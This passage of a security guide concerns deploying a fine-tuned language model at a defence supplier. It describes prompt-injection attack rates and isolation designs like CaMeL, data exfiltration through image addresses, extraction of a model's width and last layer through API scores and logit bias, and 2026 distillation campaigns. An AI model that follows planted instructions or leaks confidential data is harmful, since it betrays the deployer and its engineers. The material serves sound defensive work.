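The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Sending one blocked text 500 times achieves nothing if the filter always gives the same result. Some targets are also much harder than others. Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independent attempts would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The measured rates were probably lower because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios, while even repeated attempts failed in others.

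Attack attempts may also not be independent, because a persistent attacker learns from earlier ones and becomes more likely to succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds against chat systems. The strongest defenses that relied on the model's own judgment held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing, so a 200-round test would have found no failures in them.

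An attacker with a stolen password can send 500 questions in an afternoon, unless an alert on unusual questioning stops them. Attacking through documents allows far fewer tries, because each try needs a new document in the supplier's files and an engineer who happens to ask about it.

### Designs that limit the harm

Another approach is to assume that some planted instructions will get past every filter and to restrict what they can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one language model plans the work and another reads the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

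Suppose the supplier lets its assistant send email, and an engineer asks it to find the newest salt-water test and send a summary to Maria in quality control.

1. The planning model sees the engineer's request and a list of available tools, but no documents. It writes a short program that finds the report, has it summarized and emails the summary to Maria.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and writes the summary.
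3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool it checks the supplier's rules, for example that confidential results may not go to an outside address.

The model that reads the report can't act on a hidden instruction to email the results to a stranger, because it can't send email, and the model that wrote the program never saw the instruction. Hidden text can still make the model that reads the report write a false summary. Separating the two models doesn't prevent wrong answers, so CaMeL would do less for the supplier's present assistant, where they are the main danger.

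The protection is strong in tests, but it greatly reduces usefulness. The figures below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for all AgentDojo tasks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports results for the banking tasks. Each paper introduces a rival design. The banking rows are for GPT-5.2.

| Tasks and source | Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks solved |
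|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| | Progent | 24 of 629 | 60.8% |
| | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 60.8% |
| Banking, Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without rule checks | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| | CaMeL with rule checks | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| | Randori | 2 of 432 | 75.0% |

These results are much worse than the "comparable task performance" that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) attributes to CaMeL. The developers of rival systems ran the tests, so they had a reason to welcome low scores for CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who were extending CaMeL, also found that it lowered the success rate on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, even without rule checks. On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, it cut successful attacks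 from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction.

One drawback is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any document, so it must know in advance what form the results will take. Strict rules also forbid some legitimate work. If an engineer tells the assistant to follow the instructions in a file, the assistant must either refuse or trust whoever wrote the file. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this kind of request. The user had asked it to pay a bill as directed in a file, and the attacker had changed the file.

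The supplier can get some of the same benefit with less effort by following a rule David C passes on, that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under a strict reading, the assistant could not open the supplier's confidential reports while a subcontractor's document was in its context. That would rule out many useful questions, but the supplier could offer a separate search for outside documents. The web page should also display answers as plain text and never load pictures from the internet. Otherwise a planted instruction could make the model hide confidential data in a picture's web address, and the engineer's browser would send out the data when it requested the picture.

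### What filtering is still good for

Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without added safeguards and in 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards this effective reduce the risk but would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

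The supplier would benefit most from filtering documents as they enter the search collection. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of 5,000 reports, someone has to read 50 harmless reports, which takes a few days but doesn't delay any engineer's question. The same error rate on live questions would annoy engineers every week. A reviewer can also see any hidden text the filter has marked and ask the subcontractor how it got there.

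Filtering the model's answers can work better than filtering its input, at least for secrets that the deployer can list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that nothing leaked through output filtering in 15,000 attacks. A program can search each answer for a password or a project's code name without using a language model, but it is less likely to recognize a confidential test result that the model has reworded.

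A vendor's claim to block 99% of attacks means little unless the testers were free to adapt their attacks and planted their instructions in documents like the supplier's. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He also says that a language model may be a poor fit for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. On that basis, the supplier can let the assistant suggest a coating to an engineer who will check the specification, but should not let it approve an aircraft part based on a report that the part passed.

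## Keeping the model weights from being stolen

The NSA and its partners call a model's weights "the essence of the AI system". Someone who steals a copy can run the model without the owner's logins, filters or logs. The agencies ask deployers to give two people joint control over the weights, encrypt them, isolate them and turn off unneeded hardware connections on the storage. They also recommend guarding against electronic eavesdropping and returning as little data as possible through the API. They do not say which kinds of attackers each measure would stop.

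### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organization RAND, illustrates the value of weights with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes only the weights, the architecture (the design that the weights fit into) and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly.

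RAND leaves published models out of its study because anyone can download them. A company that runs an unchanged open-weight model still needs the hash and signature checks, but it has no reason to require two-person control over who may read the file.

The supplier's fine-tuned model needs secrecy for a different reason than GPT-4 does. RAND concentrated on weights partly because developers often collect training data from public sources and so don't have exclusive control of it. The supplier's fine-tuning documents, however, are confidential. A thief would probably prefer the documents to the weights, since a test report gives the exact result and a model may reproduce it incorrectly. Securing the weights therefore achieves little if any engineer can copy the documents onto a memory stick. The weights need about as much protection as the most sensitive document used to train them.

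### How long the file takes to leave

The supplier's 140 gigabytes of weights come to 1.12 trillion bits. Dividing that number by the outbound connection's speed in bits per second gives the shortest time an intruder would need to send out the whole file. The intruder could send less data by first compressing the weights to four bits each, which usually makes the model only slightly worse.

| Outbound speed | Full file, 140 GB | Compressed file, 35 GB |
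|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3 hours | 47 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3 days |

At the highest speed, the theft finishes before anyone has read the first alert, but at the lowest speed, security staff have at least three days to notice it.

The assistant needs very little outbound capacity. If each exchange comes to 50 kilobytes, including the document passages that the server sends to the log, the server would send 0.4 Mbit/s when answering one question per second. The supplier's engineers would probably never ask questions that fast. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would therefore be more than enough, and it wouldn't slow the arrival of new models because it applies only to outgoing data.

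The guidance doesn't include a cap on outbound bandwidth. The agencies recommend allow lists and monitoring, both of which can fail if an intruder takes over a permitted machine and nobody reads the alerts. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on output in its second-highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary standard for the most advanced AI companies, treats a physical limit on bandwidth as the control that still works when the others have failed. The supplier could start with a speed limit on its firewall. An intruder who controlled the firewall could remove that limit, but couldn't remotely speed up a slow network link.

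A cap works only if the secret is much larger than the system's normal output, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. The supplier may not meet that condition, because the thief can download the original model and needs to steal only what fine-tuning changed. Many companies fine-tune by low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original matrix of weights alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, the change takes up

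2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers

instead of 67 million, or about 0.4%. At that ratio, the supplier's secret shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 550 megabytes, and leaves at 1 Mbit/s in a little over an hour. A supplier that uses this method should keep the small adapter file under the strictest controls and not count on its size to slow a thief.

### Two-person control

The agencies want only a few privileged users to have access to the weights, under both "two-person control" and "two-person integrity". They don't define either term, but the SL5 standard does. There, two-person control means two authorized people must approve a command before the system carries it out, and two-person integrity means two authorized people must be present in the room. The supplier could require two-person control for exporting or replacing the weights and two-person integrity for opening the server cabinet.

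A written rule won't stop a dishonest administrator, so Thiergart and colleagues call for technical enforcement, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key. To split a key K, the software picks a random string R of the same length. One person receives R and the other receives K ⊕ R. Either string alone is random and reveals nothing about the key, but combining them gives

R ⊕ (K ⊕ R) = K

If either person loses their half, the key is gone. A common remedy is to make three shares, any two of which are enough to recover the key. The software treats the key as a number K, picks a random slope a, and gives person number i the value K + a × i. With a key of 7 and a slope of 3, the shares are 10, 13 and 16. The first two people subtract 10 from 13 to find the slope, then subtract the slope from 10 to get 7. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number,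 so that one share fits every possible key equally well.

Splitting the key protects the stored file, but the inference server has to read the weights whenever it starts. Somebody with full administrator rights on that server could copy them without anyone else's approval. The supplier should therefore require a second person's approval for those rights as well. This will cause delays, because even a repair on a Sunday night will need two people.

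Two-person control also depends on the second person paying attention. In a small company, the approver may be a manager who doesn't understand the command and trusts the administrator. The two could conspire, so NIST suggests rotating the duty.

### Keys in a hardware security module

The agencies recommend encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally. At the supplier, it could work like this:

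1. The administrator's software encrypts the weights with a random 32-byte key.
2. The HSM encrypts that key with a master key, which never leaves the device. The supplier stores the encrypted key beside the encrypted weights.
3. When the inference server starts, it proves its identity to the HSM and sends it the encrypted key.
4. The HSM decrypts the key and returns it over a protected connection.
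5. The server decrypts the weights as it loads them, then erases the key from its memory.

Someone who steals a disk or a backup tape gets an unreadable file. An intruder who controls the inference server is harder to stop, because that server can request the key from the HSM. The supplier could set the HSM to require approval from two people for each start, but then a power cut at night would leave the engineers without an assistant until both people had approved the restart.

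The agencies also name an HSM as one possible place to store the weights themselves, which is much less practical than using it for keys. An HSM protects a key well because the key is tiny and the device can perform every operation that uses it internally. The supplier's weights are more than four billion times larger than a 32-byte key. To protect them in the same way, the device would have to run the whole model, which would require several graphics processors. If it only stored the file and sent it to the server on request, it would do the same job as an ordinary disk at a higher price.

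Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts which work would do most for AI security. The experts ranked developing a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance, which suggests that deployers can't buy one yet, though one may become available.

### An isolated zone

The agencies suggest two alternatives to the HSM, a protected storage vault or a "highly restricted zone", which is a network segment with stricter rules. The supplier could put its encrypted archive in such a zone and let only the inference server fetch files from it.

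Protecting only the archive would leave the working copy on the inference server exposed. Thiergart and colleagues propose a more useful boundary. Their "Weight Enclaves" contain every system that reads the weights directly, including those for training, fine-tuning and answering questions. Only signed and tested code may run there, and nobody may write and try out programs interactively. People and systems outside the enclave can send requests to the model but can't open the weights file.

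The supplier should begin by finding every copy of the weights. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the established ways around a security system, and fine-tuning produces many of them. Training software regularly saves the model's current state, and ten saves of the full model take up 1.4 terabytes. The test machine may hold another copy, and so may the laptop of whoever compared the versions. The supplier should either delete each copy or give it the same protection as the original.

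### Hardware connections and eavesdropping

The agencies also advise deployers to disable communication hardware that the weight storage does not need. On the supplier's server, that means wireless adapters, spare network ports and most USB sockets. RAND mentions a harmless-looking $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Many servers contain a small management computer with its own network port, which lets an administrator restart the machine from elsewhere. The supplier can disconnect it and restart the server in person instead.

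Protection against "emanation or side channel techniques" is a more unusual measure. A computer's circuits give off faint radio waves, and its power use and timing vary with the data it processes. An eavesdropper may be able to work out secrets from these signals. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found that someone running a program on the same server as a language model can recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

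These channels usually leak slowly, so keys are a much better target than weights. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes to leak, while 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 35,000 years. A thief with the key still needs the encrypted file, but may already have it from a stolen backup.

RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are. Full protection also has to be built into the building, with the shielded rooms and dedicated, filtered power supply that the SL5 standard calls for. The supplier would do better to lock the server room, keep the cabinet away from outside walls and shared offices, and spend the rest of the money on the measures already described.

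### Why the weights can't stay encrypted

A server has to decrypt a model's weights before the model can answer a question, so an intruder with enough control over the machine may be able to read them from memory. The graphics processor produces each token by multiplying numbers by the weights, and ordinary encryption turns the weights into apparently random bits that would give meaningless results. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size.

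Confidential computing helps protect the weights while they are in memory. The processor sets aside an area of memory that the operating system and its administrators can't read, and newer graphics processors can extend this protection to their own memory. The hardware also signs a report of which firmware and software it has started, a procedure called attestation. The key service compares this report with the supplier's release record and sends the key to decrypt the weights only if the two match. A stolen administrator password would then not be enough to copy the weights from memory.

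The guidance does not mention confidential computing, although RAND includes it, "when available", in its second-highest security level. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance.

Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the protected area. The supplier has to encrypt 140 gigabytes at start-up and then perhaps 50 kilobytes per question. Calculations inside each graphics processor use unencrypted numbers and run at roughly normal speed, so the slowdown should be small for a large model that answers short questions. It could be greater when several processors share a model, because they exchange results for every token and those links need encryption too. The supplier should time its own questions with the feature on and off before relying on it.

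Physical access is the weak point. An attacker at the machine can place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory and interfere with the data passing between them. Researchers published working attacks of this kind on Intel and AMD server processors in 2025. Graphics processors may inherit the problem. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Blackwell, a recent NVIDIA design, memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's protected area. They add that the threat models of commercial products exclude physical attacks, and warn that a hostile host machine might combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

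Confidential computing is most useful to a deployer that rents a private cloud and does not want the cloud operator's administrators to read its weights remotely. In the supplier's own building, it would stop an outsider with a stolen password but might not stop an administrator, who may also have physical access to the servers.

### Extraction and inversion

The agencies advise that APIs return "only the minimal data required for the task to inhibit model inversion". The advice is sound, but it appears under the heading on protecting weights, and model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer its training data, not its weights. Reconstructing all or part of a model from its outputs is called model extraction.

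In an inversion attack on the supplier, a spy with an engineer's password might type the beginning of a sentence from a test report and let the assistant finish it with the number of hours until the coating failed. If the API also returned the model's score for each possible number, the spy could see whether one scored far above the rest, which would suggest that the model had memorized it. Without scores, the spy can ask 20 times and see whether the same number keeps coming back. Hiding the scores slows the attack, but it can't protect a confidential fact that appears in the answer itself.

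Extraction takes two main forms. In distillation, the attacker collects thousands of answers and trains another model to imitate them. This needs only ordinary text, so returning minimal output barely hinders it, and the supplier has to rely on limiting the number of questions and noticing unusual volumes. The attacker can also start from the same public model that the supplier fine-tuned, which is free to download. The other form recovers some of the actual weights, and access to the model's scores helps the attacker a great deal.

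### How scores reveal a model's width

Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract precise information of this kind from commercial language models. They started from the last step of the calculation. After processing a prompt p, the model has reduced it to a list of h numbers, g(p). The length h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. To score every token in a vocabulary of v tokens, the model multiplies this list by its last layer, a matrix W with v rows and h columns:

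z = W · g(p)

The result z contains v scores. In Meta's LLaMA 65B model, for example, h is 8,192 and v is 32,000.

Now suppose an attacker sends n different prompts and writes the scores for each as one column of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix whose columns are the n hidden lists, then

Q = W · H

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a sum of multiples of the others. H has only h rows, so its rank can't exceed h, and multiplying it by W can't raise the rank. So the rank of Q is at most h, however many prompts the attacker sends. With more than h varied prompts, it will almost always be exactly h.

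A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows why. Suppose the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt with the hidden list (3, 1) gets the scores 3, 1, 4 and 5. A prompt with the list (1, 2) gets 1, 2, 3 and 0. A third prompt, with (5, 5), gets 5, 5, 10 and 5, which is the first set of scores plus twice the second. The scores for any other prompt can also be made by adding multiples of the first two sets. The attacker never sees the hidden lists but can conclude from this pattern that they contain two numbers.

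In a real model, rounding errors keep any column from being an exact mixture of others, so the attacker instead calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction. Values produced by rounding are tiny compared with the real ones, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large values grew with each query until it reached 2,048. The method's estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 of its dimensions.

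The same calculation yields the last layer itself, W, but multiplied by an unknown matrix G. The attacker can't tell W · G from W using any set of scores, because a model with the last layer W · G and the hidden lists G⁻¹ · g(p) would give exactly the same answers.

### What the attack cost and how providers responded

Commercial APIs did not return every score. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues recovered four more scores with each query by adding a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already first. A log probability is a score minus a constant that is the same for every token in that query. Subtracting the first token's log probability from a biased token's removes the constant, and subtracting B then leaves the true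 difference between their scores.

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the sizes the researchers found:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

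Carlini and colleagues chose not to extract the last layers of the newer models. The layers they did extract were a small share of each model. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath the last one and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and reports a way to detect a narrow hidden layer, but not to copy its weights.

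OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs. A user on OpenAI's forum reports in *Logit_bias not working as expected* that OpenAI now calculates the log probabilities it returns as if the customer had added no bias. That would block this method, but scores still reveal other details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only one API call to identify the number format a model used for its scores.

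The supplier loses nothing when someone discovers its model's width, since the developer has published it. The supplier should still turn off both scores and biases on the inference server, because the engineers' web page needs only text. Turning off the scores alone would not be enough, because Carlini and colleagues could recover them from the chosen tokens by adjusting the biases, though this took about 15 times as many queries.

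### Which attackers each level should stop

RAND sorts security measures into five levels by the attackers they should usually defeat. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. The measures in the top row of this table come from the SL5 standard, which is named after RAND's highest level and has the same aim.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
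| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Enclaves with no outside connection; two people always present |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in their standard operations | Isolated storage; fewer communication links; limits on output speed; confidential computing; basic protection against emanations |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; dedicated machines; interfaces that make copying harder |
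| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keys in a management system; weights only on servers; records of access |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption; access control |

The 2024 guidance is uneven when measured against this scale. Two-person control belongs to SL3, while isolated storage and protection against emanations belong to SL4. The guidance omits two other SL4 measures, limits on output speed and confidential computing. A deployer could follow the guidance, pay for shielding against foreign spies, and still leave a 10 Gbit/s connection through which an ordinary criminal could steal the model in two minutes.

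RAND's levels have weaknesses too. They rest on interviews with 32 experts and published cases of attacks, not on tests showing that a system at a given level withstands the attacks it is meant to stop. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but agreed much less about what states can do. RAND also had in mind models that take up terabytes, which are harder to steal than the supplier's 140 gigabytes. The levels cover only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set for know-how, which can leak in a brief conversation.

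SL5 is a goal that the largest AI companies are still some way from reaching. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker SL5 is meant to stop as the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. Their task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, but doubts that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. In the undated talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, and stressed that no public information confirms this.

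SL3 is an ambitious but sensible target for the supplier. The SL3 measures include compliance with NIST's SP 800-171, which the supplier probably has to follow anyway. But in its own threat model, the supplier identifies a foreign intelligence service as the likely thief, and a mid-sized manufacturer can't realistically build to SL4.

The supplier can instead make the weights less worth stealing by fine-tuning the model only on routine documents that teach it the company's terminology, and having the assistant look up confidential test results through document search. The assistant might answer less fluently, and the search would bring in text that could contain planted instructions. But a thief who copied the weights would get little more than a public model that knows the company's terminology, and the test results would stay in folders whose permissions the supplier can change at any time.

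## Monitoring, incident response, backup and deletion

Because an attacker may get past every defence on the server, the NSA and its partners ask deployers to record what the system does, raise alerts, cut off suspected attackers quickly and keep backups that nobody can change. They also ask deployers to delete leftover sensitive material so that nobody can recover it. Unchangeable backups and irretrievable deletion conflict when they apply to the same data, and the agencies do not say which should take priority.

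### What each log can reveal

The agencies ask for logs of inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and for monitoring of changes to the model's architecture and settings. At the supplier, the records could work like this:

| Record | What the supplier would keep | Attack it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each question, with the user's name and the time | A spy using an engineer's stolen session asks about one test report after another |
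| Outputs | Each answer | The model recites confidential results, or its advice changes after tampering |
| Intermediate states | The passages that document search added, and the filter's verdict on them | A subcontractor's report contains a planted instruction |
| Errors | Failed logins, refused requests and crashes | Someone tries folders they may not open, or sends malformed requests to exploit a flaw |
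| Configuration changes | Hashes of the weights and template, the server's settings, and who changed them | Somebody swaps the weights or turns the model's scores back on |

A thief who copies the weights file may leave no trace in these records. To detect the theft, the supplier also needs the server's record of who opened the file and the firewall's record of outgoing data.

Text logs need little space. If the engineers ask 2,000 questions a day and each exchange takes up 50 kilobytes, the log grows by 100 megabytes a day, or 25 gigabytes in a working year. The log server should accept new entries from the inference server but reject changes to old ones, so that an intruder on the inference server can't erase the evidence.

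### What "intermediate states" can mean

The agencies do not define "intermediate states". Read literally, the phrase covers the lists of numbers that a language model calculates between its layers. A model with 70 billion weights might have 80 layers and a width of 8,192. At two bytes per number, one list per layer takes up

80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 megabytes

for every token. An exchange of 2,000 tokens would produce 2.6 gigabytes, and a day's questions more than five terabytes. Nobody at the supplier could interpret the numbers anyway.

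Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this the model's "internal record for working through a task". A reviewer might learn from it that the model noticed a planted instruction and followed it, although the written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. If the supplier's model writes out its reasoning, that text belongs in the log and needs the same protection as the answers, since it may quote the same confidential documents.

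The supplier's most useful intermediate records come from the steps around the model. They include the exact text that the web page sent to the inference server, the source of each passage, and the result of the permission check. If the assistant recommends the wrong coating, a reviewer can use these records to trace the answer to the doctored report.

### Measuring drift

The agencies tell deployers to watch for data drift, a change over time in what the system receives, because it could be a sign of compromise. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the earlier share of each type of request, e, with its current share, a:

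PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all types. Suppose the supplier sorts its engineers' questions into three types:

| Type of question | Earlier share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and coatings | 70% | 50% | −0.20 × ln(0.50/0.70) ≈ 0.067 |
| Drafting text | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Test results | 10% | 30% | 0.20 × ln(0.30/0.10) ≈ 0.220 |

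The PSI is about 0.29, above the common alarm level of 0.25. When a share falls, both factors are negative and their product is positive, so a fall in one type can't cancel a rise in another. The alarm level is a rule of thumb, and the PSI does not correspond to any particular probability of an attack.

If questions about test results triple, a spy may be collecting the results, or the company may have just finished testing a new part. The PSI formula uses only each topic's share of the questions, so it can't distinguish the two. It can also miss a real attack, because a spy who adds 40 questions about test results to 1,960 ordinary ones produces a PSI of only about 0.003.

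Small numbers of questions cause the opposite problem. With three types and only 20 questions in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.2. If a type has no questions in at least one period, PSI can't be calculated, because the formula would require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero.

The supplier can also apply the measure to answers. If the mix of questions stays the same but the assistant starts recommending one coating far more often, the cause is probably in the model, the template or the documents. Drift is also useful for routine maintenance, since a growing share of questions about parts that the fine-tuning documents never covered suggests that the model needs updating.

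### Probing and bulk collection

The agencies also recommend alerts for "oracle-style" attacks. In these, an attacker sends many slightly different inputs and learns from each reply, for instance by rewording a blocked request until the filter lets it through. Someone could also collect answers in bulk to train another model or piece together confidential documents.

A simple program can count each account's questions per hour and the share the filter blocked. It can also compare the wording of recent questions and flag any account that keeps sending nearly the same one. A patient spy might ask only ten questions a day, so the supplier should also count how many different confidential documents each person's questions have drawn on over three months.

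The threshold depends on how many alerts the supplier can investigate. With 200 engineers, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of them each day produces two false alarms, which one person can check by telephone. At 5% there would be ten, and the checks would soon become careless.

In their closing list, the agencies recommend "user and entity behavior analytics", software that learns the usual activity of each account and device. It is most useful against insiders, whose logins are valid. But it first needs some weeks of history, and an employee who was already stealing documents then would look normal.

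### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest known cases of bulk collection of model answers involve commercial models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder.

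Anthropic made further accusations in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for individual companies. OpenAI disclosed a campaign of its own later that month, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* summarizes the numbers. Dividing requests by accounts shows how much the methods differed:

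| Disclosed by | Whom it blamed | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million in three months | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 56 |
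| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot, for part of the activity | About 16,000 in two days | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

A limit on requests per account could have caught the Alibaba campaign but not the one against OpenAI, where users sent an average of four requests each. OpenAI identified those requests by a shared extraction pattern. The Alibaba accounts were also identifiable because they sent the same fixed prompt telling Claude to reveal its reasoning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba e DeepSeek*.

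In the February cases, Anthropic connected accounts through their internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

The campaigns continued after they were detected. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

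All these figures come from the companies that say they were attacked, and outsiders can't check them. The companies also have interests at stake. Anthropic, for example, used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. It also says the cases in its September report are not typical misuse. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the campaign it reported to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI also did not say how many of the extraction attempts worked.

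In September, the US government supported the accusations in an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August. The list may mix up different versions of DeepSeek's models.

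The three agencies advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information with other providers, and to "subtly alter" answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers would be dangerous at the supplier, because an engineer wrongly flagged as a spy might receive bad advice about an aircraft part. Blocking the account and telephoning the engineer would be safer. The supplier also has an easier task than Anthropic, because its accounts belong to employees with security keys. An attacker can't open thousands of new ones, so a limit on each account works much better.

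### An incident at the supplier

Suppose an alert wakes the supplier's administrator at 02:10 on a Wednesday. The account of an engineer who went home at six the previous evening has been used to submit 180 nearly identical questions in an hour, each beginning with a sentence from a confidential test report.

The agencies want deployers to be able to block a suspected user immediately. For example, if malware on an engineer's laptop steals a session token, disabling the engineer's account might leave the attacker's session open, so the administrator also cancels the token.

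The administrator then compares the server's files with the release record. The weights match, but somebody has deleted the chat template's standing instruction not to quote whole test reports. Engineers can't edit the template, so the attacker must have broken into the server itself.

The agencies recommend having a way to cut all inbound connections to the AI system in a major incident. At 02:40 the security chief uses the firewall to close the routes from the laptops and the web page. Nobody restarts the server, because a restart would erase its memory, which may show how the intruder got in. The agencies mention only inbound connections, but a program left on the server could still send data out, so the supplier should close the outbound routes too. This matters even more for AI agents.

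According to the logs, the intruder sent a malformed question at 23:40 that exploited an unpatched flaw in the inference server. The supplier had made the weights read-only but had forgotten to do the same for the template. Outgoing data was capped at 1 Mbit/s, so at most 1.35 gigabytes could have left in three hours, which is less than 1% of the full weights. A 550-megabyte adapter file could still have been copied in that time. If the supplier fine-tuned the model with an adapter, it has to assume that the file was stolen unless the firewall's records show otherwise.

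On Wednesday the administrator copies the server's memory and disks as evidence, then builds a new virtual machine with the flaw patched. After checking the archive's signature and hashes, the administrator restores the weights, template and settings from it, and replaces every key and certificate that was on the old server because the intruder may have copied them.

The new server has to pass the standard tests before a few engineers try it on Thursday. If nothing unusual happens, everyone gets the assistant back on Friday. Meanwhile, the output log lists every answer the model gave while the template was altered, and the engineers who received those answers recheck any they have used.

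The supplier must also report the break-in. The guidance lists CISA's 24-hour operations center and the FBI's field offices as contacts. The standard cybersecurity clause in defense contracts has long required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery and to preserve images of affected machines for at least 90 days.

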